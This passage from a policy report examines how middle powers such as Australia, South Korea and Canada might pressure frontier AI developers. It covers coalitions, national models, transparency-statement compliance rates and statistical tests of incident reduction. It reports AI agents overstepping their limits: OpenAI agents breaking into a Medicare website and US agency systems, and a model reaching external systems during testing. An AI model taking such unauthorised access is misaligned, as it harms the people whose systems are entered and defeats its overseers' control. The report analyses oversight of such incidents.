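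The Medicare breach a month later supports this advice, because Services Australia could have fixed the weakness that let the agent in. Woodward and Rogoyski find that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions. But Home Affairs itself warned that AI has cut the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it from days to hours. An agency that fixes its systems by hand may not keep up with attackers who use the best models.

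### Downloadable and national models as a fallback

A government can more convincingly threaten to bar a developer if local firms have another model to use. If Australia barred a developer for breaking Australian safety rules, the hardware shop could switch its refund agent to a model with published weights.

The best of these models are good enough for much ordinary work. In July 2026 British and American institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to publish its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A refund agent needs far less skill than this, but a national cyber-security agency might need the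 stronger models.

Downloadable models also weaken a government's control. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and anyone running a copy could remove them. A regulator that bars a closed model could therefore push the shop towards a less safe one. The supply of downloadable models is not guaranteed either, since reports in July said Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with computers to run them. They estimate the cost at between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

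Training a national model from scratch costs far more. If current trends continue, one training run for the largest models will cost over $1 billion by 2027. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build national models. It dropped Naver's team in January 2026, partly because Naver's model used components from a Chinese one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but still relies on American chips. Japan has settled for a limited fallback, and India concentrates on models for its own languages.

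A national model gives a government bargaining power, even if it is worse than the best American one, when ministers could tolerate losing the American model for a few months and its developer believes they would. South Korea is probably closest to this, since Microsoft estimated that the best South Korean model was about six months behind the frontier. There is no public sign that South Korea has used its models to demand safety changes from a foreign developer.

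### Proposals for a coalition

At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that democratic middle powers could work together to counter the breakdown of the world order, as Emerson (2026) recounts in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*. Several writers have applied this idea to AI, although Carney's proposal was not specifically about it.

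The most ambitious plan is to build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build them by pooling computing power. Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes what such a project would involve and says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the project would never work. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend over $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, and thinks no coalition of middle powers could come close. A coalition could train one model without matching all of that spending, but it would have to keep paying for new ones.

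Other writers prefer narrower cooperation. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that Britain and Canada should collaborate on putting AI to use. By contrast, the economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that plans to gain influence through closer integration with American developers would only deepen Europe's dependence.

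BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) deals most directly with safety. At a Canadian event in June, one speaker said that Canada lacked the leverage to make demands alone. Another claimed that people inside the American developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". The speaker did not name them, and employees' private views may have little effect on what their companies do. The same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, but a coalition led by the United States would be poorly suited to putting pressure on American companies.

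### What would hold a coalition together

A coalition can win changes that no member could get alone. Suppose, as before, that a developer takes in $500 million in revenue a year in each country, and that a safety rule would require $600 million of retraining. If running the service costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue, a year's exclusion from one country would cost the developer $200 million in profit, so it would refuse to comply. Exclusion from four countries would cost it $800 million, so it would retrain.

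The developer could instead try to break up the coalition. If two of the four countries left, it would lose only $400 million by refusing, which is $200 million less than the cost of complying. It could therefore afford to offer each of the two up to $100 million to leave. It might not have to spend extra money, since it could promise them a data centre it already planned to build somewhere. The American government could make a similar offer with lower tariffs.

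The coalition's threat also has to be believable. If the developer sees only a 50% chance that members would exclude it, its expected loss from the four countries' threat is $400 million, and the coalition would need seven members to make compliance the cheaper choice. But a larger coalition is harder to hold together, because each new member is another government that might accept an offer.

Some kinds of joint action give members less reason to leave.

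| Joint action | What members gain | What could break it up |
|---|---|---|
| Common incident reporting | A warning to one member reaches all of them | Little, since a member that leaves loses the warnings |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Less duplicated work for institutes and developers | Doubts about the quality of another member's tests |
| Joint purchasing | Larger contracts with the same safety clauses | An agency that needs the product and waives the clause |
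| Shared conditions of entry | A larger market behind each demand | Offers of investment or lower tariffs |

Shared incident reporting is the best place to start. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Canadian website, Canada could warn Australia, where the same agent might have tried something similar. A single form would put little burden on developers, so they would have no strong reason to pay a member country to leave. Governments would find out about failures sooner, though reporting alone would not make any model safer.

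Recognising each other's tests is less useful for now. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. Even if Singapore accepted a Canadian finding that a model was dangerous, neither country's institute could keep that model off the market.

Governments could begin joint purchasing with a common contract clause on reporting break-ins. Each would still buy separately, so they would not have to agree on a product. Shared conditions for market entry need stronger commitments. Each government could write the conditions into its own law, so that a minister could not quietly waive them in return for a data centre.

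The EU goes further, because its members can overrule a regulator that is too lenient. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish privacy regulator leads cases against them. In December 2020 it proposed fining Meta's WhatsApp at most €50 million. Other countries' regulators objected, and in 2021 the EU's data protection board made Ireland reconsider, which led to a final fine of €225 million. Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea have no common body with this power and are unlikely to create one soon.

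### Copying the EU's rules

Instead of forming a coalition, a small state could copy the EU's AI Act. Whether this would improve the models depends on how developers comply with the EU's version. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers better documents. They also cite Iradukunda, who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide.

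Copying the EU's rules would do little to change how models are trained. If Iradukunda is right, Singapore gets the safer model without passing a law, and if Christoph is right, the developer can comply with Singapore's law by producing more documents. A local law could still require the developer to notify Singapore's own officials and let them impose penalties. An importing country could therefore leave most model testing to the EU, as long as the EU enforces its rules, and legislate only for what it needs locally.

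A copied law may also work less well than the original. Canada based its Online News Act on a 2021 Australian law, and Meta blocked news in both countries. In Australia, Meta restored news after about a week, when the government agreed to amend the law, and then signed deals with publishers. In Canada, the block has lasted more than three years. Meta may have cared less about news by 2023, or feared that other countries would demand payment if it gave in twice. A developer that follows the EU's AI Act to keep a market of 450 million people might still refuse to follow the same rules in Singapore, which has about six million.

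## Which approaches show measurable effects

South Korea has a general AI law, Singapore has a detailed framework for agents, and Australia has announced six duties for frontier developers. None of this shows that any agent has become safer. Evidence about a rule has four levels, illustrated here with the hardware shop's refund agent.

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | The text of the rule | The government tells shops to cap refunds |
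| Compliance on paper | Policies, statements or signatures | The shop writes a policy with a $500 daily cap |
| Changed conduct | What a firm or developer does, compared with what it would otherwise have done | The payment software blocks a refund that it would once have paid |
| Less harm | Incidents, compared with those at similar firms outside the rule | The shop and its customers lose less money to wrong refunds |

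Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The shop could write the policy but never change its software, or add a cap that fraudsters avoid by making smaller claims.

### Participation in voluntary schemes

More than 60 companies gave feedback on the Singapore government's IMDA framework, more than 20 contributed to its testing kit, and five became accredited testers. This participation is weak evidence even of compliance on paper, because companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, and some of them sell agents or tests.

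The framework's case studies come closer to showing what companies do. In one, testers asked City Developments' agent indirect questions from seven accounts. But a company that tests this thoroughly might have done so without official advice. IMDA could learn more by randomly sampling firms that use agents, including some that have never heard of the framework, and checking how many have spending caps, logs and a way to stop the agent.

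The *Responsible AI Index 2024*, a survey of Australian businesses commissioned by the government's National AI Centre, found that 78% believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Asking firms to assess themselves is therefore a poor substitute for checking their practices. The survey covered AI in general, not agents specifically, and a single survey cannot show whether government advice raised either number.

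Canada has had a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI since September 2023. Its signatories include the model developer Cohere and the telecoms company Telus. Signing doesn't show that a company changed its conduct, because one that already did everything in the code could sign without changing anything. To show an effect, a signatory would need to identify something it started doing because of the code, such as a new test before release.

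### One Australian rule, five compliance rates

Compliance is easier to check in government, at least when agencies have to publish something. Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024. It required most federal agencies to appoint an official accountable for AI and to publish a "transparency statement" by 28 February 2025, explaining how they use AI and what safeguards they have. An agency that ignores the policy faces no penalty.

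By the Monday after the deadline, 55 Australian government agencies had published an AI transparency statement and 37 had not, according to InnovationAus' *Dozens of Agencies Miss Major AI Transparency Deadline* (2025). Wilson's ABC News investigation, *Dozens of Australian government agencies miss AI transparency deadlines*, presented the missed deadlines as the first failure of the government's decision to let agencies police their own use of AI.

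Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, then tried to find the statements as a member of the public would. Their early results, in ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, suggested that the policy was not working. But when they met the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, it gave them a list of 92 agencies, all of which it considered compliant. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, compared this list with their own and found 30 more bodies that the policy might cover but that seemed to have no statement.

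| How to count | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published just after the deadline, out of agencies the DTA considers bound | 55 of 92 | 60% |
| Easy to find six months later, out of all federal bodies on the researchers' list | 29 of 224 | 13% |
| Found after a deeper search, out of the same list | 101 of 224 | 45% |
| Published by November 2025, according to the DTA | 92 of 92 | 100% |
| The same, if the policy also binds the 30 other bodies | 92 of 122 | 75% |

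The 13% and 45% figures understate compliance, because the list of 224 includes intelligence agencies, corporations and others that the policy does not bind. The 100% figure overstates it, because the DTA's list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014 and for which the researchers found no website or statement. The true rate is probably between 75% and 100%. The 30 other bodies include the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, although some of them may be exempt.

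By all of these counts except the strictest, agencies published far more than they would have without the rule, although some took longer than the six months the government allowed.

### What the statements reveal about conduct

A published statement can still contain very little information. Weatherall and colleagues read 110 statements, some of them from agencies that published voluntarily. Fourteen agencies said they did not use AI, and in five cases the researchers could not tell whether the agency used it. The online safety regulator, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI" for various office functions. Fourteen statements did not mention human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

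Part of the problem was the DTA's standard, which asks agencies to describe uses where the public may "directly interact with, or be significantly impacted by," AI without human review. Nineteen statements denied any such use by repeating or paraphrasing that wording, so a reader cannot tell whether an agency has no public chatbot or has one whose answers a person checks. The difference would matter a great deal for an agent that handles welfare claims.

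A good transparency statement does not guarantee good practice either. The law firm Mallesons' *AI transparency in government leaderboard* ranked the tax office and Services Australia among the best agencies for transparency. But the national audit office, ANAO, examined how the tax office governs, builds and monitors its AI, and found the arrangements only "partly effective". Services Australia ran the old Medicare website that OpenAI's agent broke into. The agency did not break its promises, because a transparency statement does not cover the security of old websites. But its high ranking did not show how exposed it was to other people's agents.

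Disclosure is worse for automated decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that OAIC, the privacy and information regulator, reviewed 23 agencies whose governing laws let them automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed doing so, and none had published a policy on it. For 74%, public information did not reveal whether they automated decisions. Some of these agencies may never have used their power to automate, so the review does not show how many broke the law.

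The statements do let outsiders notice when an agency changes its position. APS AI Tracker is a website that uses an AI model to summarise changes to the statements. Its page *Department of Education* records that in April 2026 the department dropped a commitment that members of the public contacting it would not deal with a chatbot or similar agent. The department now says that staff make all decisions. Six months later OAIC itself replaced a statement that it did not use AI with one that lists its uses and a register of them (APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*). These edits show that some agencies keep their statements up to date, but outsiders still have to trust the agencies' accounts of what the AI does.

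Public scrutiny may also have changed the DTA's own conduct. Weatherall and colleagues recommended that it publish every link in one place, and the agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* now does so. The improvement is small, but it is one of the few changes in this area with a plausible and visible cause.

State governments have more basic gaps. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes a 2026 report on New South Wales, which warned that such gaps reduce confidence that agencies have properly tested their AI tools. A 2025 report had already recommended a central inventory. Agencies also said some staff use unauthorised AI tools, which an official inventory would probably miss.

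Since 2020, Canada has had a stricter rule that requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before launching a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions about people. A fair compliance rate would divide the number of published assessments by the number of systems the rule covers. Dividing by every AI system in government would repeat the mistake of counting intelligence agencies in Australia's total. It would make compliance look much worse than it is by including systems that don't need an assessment, such as a tool that transcribes meetings.

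### South Korea's first year

South Korea's AI Basic Act is still in its grace period, so a low number of orders or fines in 2026 would be very weak evidence that companies are complying. The 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk show that companies are paying attention, but not how many of them changed a product.

In South Korea, privacy law led to the clearest change in a foreign developer's conduct. DeepSeek corrected its app after the privacy regulator secured a suspension of new downloads. The AI Basic Act may eventually have similar effects, but DeepSeek made its changes before the Act took effect, so they are not evidence that it works.

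Public bodies will soon have to publish much more about their AI services. A separate law on AI in government took effect on 28 August 2026. Under a new rule, 1,091 ministries, local governments, education offices and public institutions must disclose these services every year, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The first lists, due in December 2026, will cover services that a body built, bought or subscribed to and will name the underlying models.

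If the lists are complete, South Korea's government will be able to see which public bodies depend on a particular American or Chinese model. Australia does not require its transparency statements to include this information. The lists will still show only what was declared, so South Korea will have to check them against an independent source, such as purchasing records, to find undeclared services.

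### What financial supervisors have counted

Financial supervisors can examine how a firm uses AI instead of relying on its public statements. In its 2024 review of 23 licensed firms, ASIC examined 624 uses of AI that the firms had introduced or were developing, so it could compare each firm's policies with its practices.

ASIC's review found that nearly half of the firms had no policies on fairness or bias, but this finding cannot show whether supervision has since narrowed the gap. To find out, ASIC would have to ask the same firms the same questions again. It should preferably also include firms that were not in the first review, because the reviewed firms knew ASIC was watching and so had an extra reason to improve.

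OSFI's and MAS's new guidelines do not apply until 2027, but banks may already be preparing inventories and tests. The supervisors should therefore count gaps now, so that they have a baseline to compare with the first results under the new rules.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

Australia's response to the Medicare breach is the best recent test of whether a country that imports AI can change a frontier developer's conduct. OpenAI did change several things, but how much of that can be credited to Australia depends on when each change was made.

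| Change | When it became public | Could Australian pressure explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that aligns safety practices with Californian and EU rules | 28 May 2026 | No, because the breach had not happened |
| Tighter isolation, network access and permissions for research systems; a pause in the largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | No, because OpenAI had not told Australia |
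| An apology, the names of four affected agencies and a local taskforce | 28–29 September | Very probably |
| Immediate incident reporting and an "immediate intervention" system | 6 October | Perhaps in part |

The August changes were the most important for preventing another break-in, because they limited what research agents could reach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links them to an unreleased model that accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company's security team had also recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so that may have contributed. But the Australian government did not know about the breach until September, so it could not have asked for the changes.

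After Albanese made the breach public, OpenAI had an obvious reason to respond to Australia in particular. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company set up a local taskforce on the cyber risks of AI. Albanese called OpenAI "very constructive and open", according to *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026). His remark is evidence of better relations with the government, which could lead to safer models but don't show that the models are safer.

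The changes announced in October are harder to attribute. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee that the company had made incident reporting immediate and was introducing a system to intervene if it found that its agents were capable of unauthorised actions (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Immediate reporting directly addresses Australia's main complaint. But by then OpenAI had another reason to adopt it, because its agents had also accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

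Laws in larger markets also encouraged such commitments. OpenAI's May framework (2026) explains how the company's practices match California's law and the EU's code. Much of the framework applies an approach the company already used, so it is stronger evidence of formal compliance than of changed conduct. Still, a company already preparing to report serious incidents to Californian and European officials would have found it easier to promise the same to Australia.

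Australia probably caused the apology and the taskforce, and may have hastened the promise of immediate reporting, but it probably did not cause the tighter controls on research agents. This case is weaker evidence of leverage than the DeepSeek case, where the company's corrections closely matched the regulator's complaints and some of the corrections applied only in South Korea.

OpenAI also kept some control over how it answered. It and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled the hearing. OpenAI appeared five days later but sent Kwon instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted Altman's absence.

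OpenAI's promise of "immediate" reporting still needs to be tested, and the company can report a breach only after noticing it. An Australian official could ask when each incident since the promise happened, when OpenAI discovered it and when OpenAI told the victim. If OpenAI now tells victims within hours of discovering a breach instead of weeks, the promise has changed its conduct.

### Why a fall in harm is hard to detect

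Serious incidents are probably rare for any one agent, so a study needs a very large number of agents to tell whether a rule prevents them. This is true even of a very successful rule, such as a hypothetical one that halved the share of deployed agents causing a serious incident each year, from 2% to 1%.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of agents they would need to follow for a year in each group is approximately:

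(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the final term is the square of the difference researchers hope to detect. They would need about 4,600 agents in total, and could expect 46 serious incidents in the group without the rule and 23 in the group with it.

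A small study could easily mislead, even if a rule halves the risk of incidents. With 100 agents in each group, researchers would expect two incidents without the rule and one with it, but the group with the rule would have about a 39% chance of having at least as many incidents as the other. A regulator that followed 500 agents in each group would need more than four and a half years to collect enough data, and developers would replace the underlying models several times in that period.

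Agents that share a model can fail together, so the study needs a larger sample to keep one bad update from looking like dozens of separate failures. If the study includes sets of 50 agents on the same model, and failures within each set have a correlation of just 0.02, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or almost two, to about 4,600 in each comparison group.

Many incidents also go unreported. If regulators hear about only one in ten, the rates they see fall to 0.2 and 0.1 per 100, and they would need about 23,500 agents in each group to detect the difference. Reports can be late too. Australian government agencies were taking three months to report data breaches, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026), despite a legal duty to report serious ones.

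An effective reporting duty could make the official figures look worse. Suppose firms without the duty have 2 serious incidents per 100 agents and disclose 10% of them, while firms with it have 1 per 100 and disclose 40%. Regulators would see 0.2 incidents per 100 agents in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the reported rate would be twice as high under the duty even though it had halved the actual rate.

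Complaint totals have the same weakness, because a rise could mean either that programs have become less fair or that people are better informed. White reports that OAIC received 60% more complaints in 2025–26 than the year before. The new privacy rule on automated decisions will probably affect the number again, since more people will complain if more learn that a program helped to refuse them a loan.

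### Reports and comparisons that would supply the data

Regulators first need to know how many agents are in use, because 20 reported incidents could come from 200 agents or from 200,000. South Korea's lists of public-sector AI services could provide part of this total if public bodies separate agents from simpler tools. The inventories described in guidelines from Singapore's MAS and Canada's OSFI could do the same for banks.

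Each incident report should record whether an agent was involved, the model and version, what the agent did, how much harm resulted, and whether a person had approved the action. Banks already have to notify financial supervisors of serious malfunctions, so supervisors could begin quickly by just adding a few questions to the form. Requiring frontier developers to report incidents would cover cases like the Medicare breach, which no deployer could have reported.

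Counting near misses would show an effect much sooner because they are more common. Suppose a checkpoint blocks at least one dangerous action by 20 of every 100 agents in a year, and a new rule on permissions cuts this to 10. By the same formula, about 200 agents in each group would be enough to detect the change. But the regulator would have to confirm that real harm falls when near misses do, because a firm could otherwise improve its figures by turning off the checkpoint that records them.

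The fairest way to compare results with and without a control would be to introduce it at different times in otherwise similar organisations. A government with 400 agents in its agencies could give stricter permissions to a randomly chosen half in January and to the rest in July. For the first six months, the main difference between the groups would be the permissions. Governments already introduce many systems in stages, so choosing the order at random would add little cost. However, an agency should not delay a control it already knows is necessary.

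South Korea could run a cheaper test around the end of its grace period. Before the period ends, an official could check whether a random sample of Korean websites with AI chat services tells users they are dealing with AI, then repeat the check six months after fines begin. About 150 websites in each round would be enough to detect a rise in compliance from 60% to 75%. Other events could also affect the result, but the test would measure companies' behavior directly instead of relying on their own accounts of it.

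There are too few frontier developers for such comparisons, but each has an enormous number of runs. If OpenAI's research agents tried to break into an outside system once in every 10 million runs, a billion runs would contain about 100 attempts. A drop to 50 over the next billion would be very unlikely to happen by chance, provided the tasks were similar and the company searched just as carefully both times. Australia could ask for this rate as part of its planned reporting duty, and let an independent evaluator search a sample of the logs for attempts the company missed.
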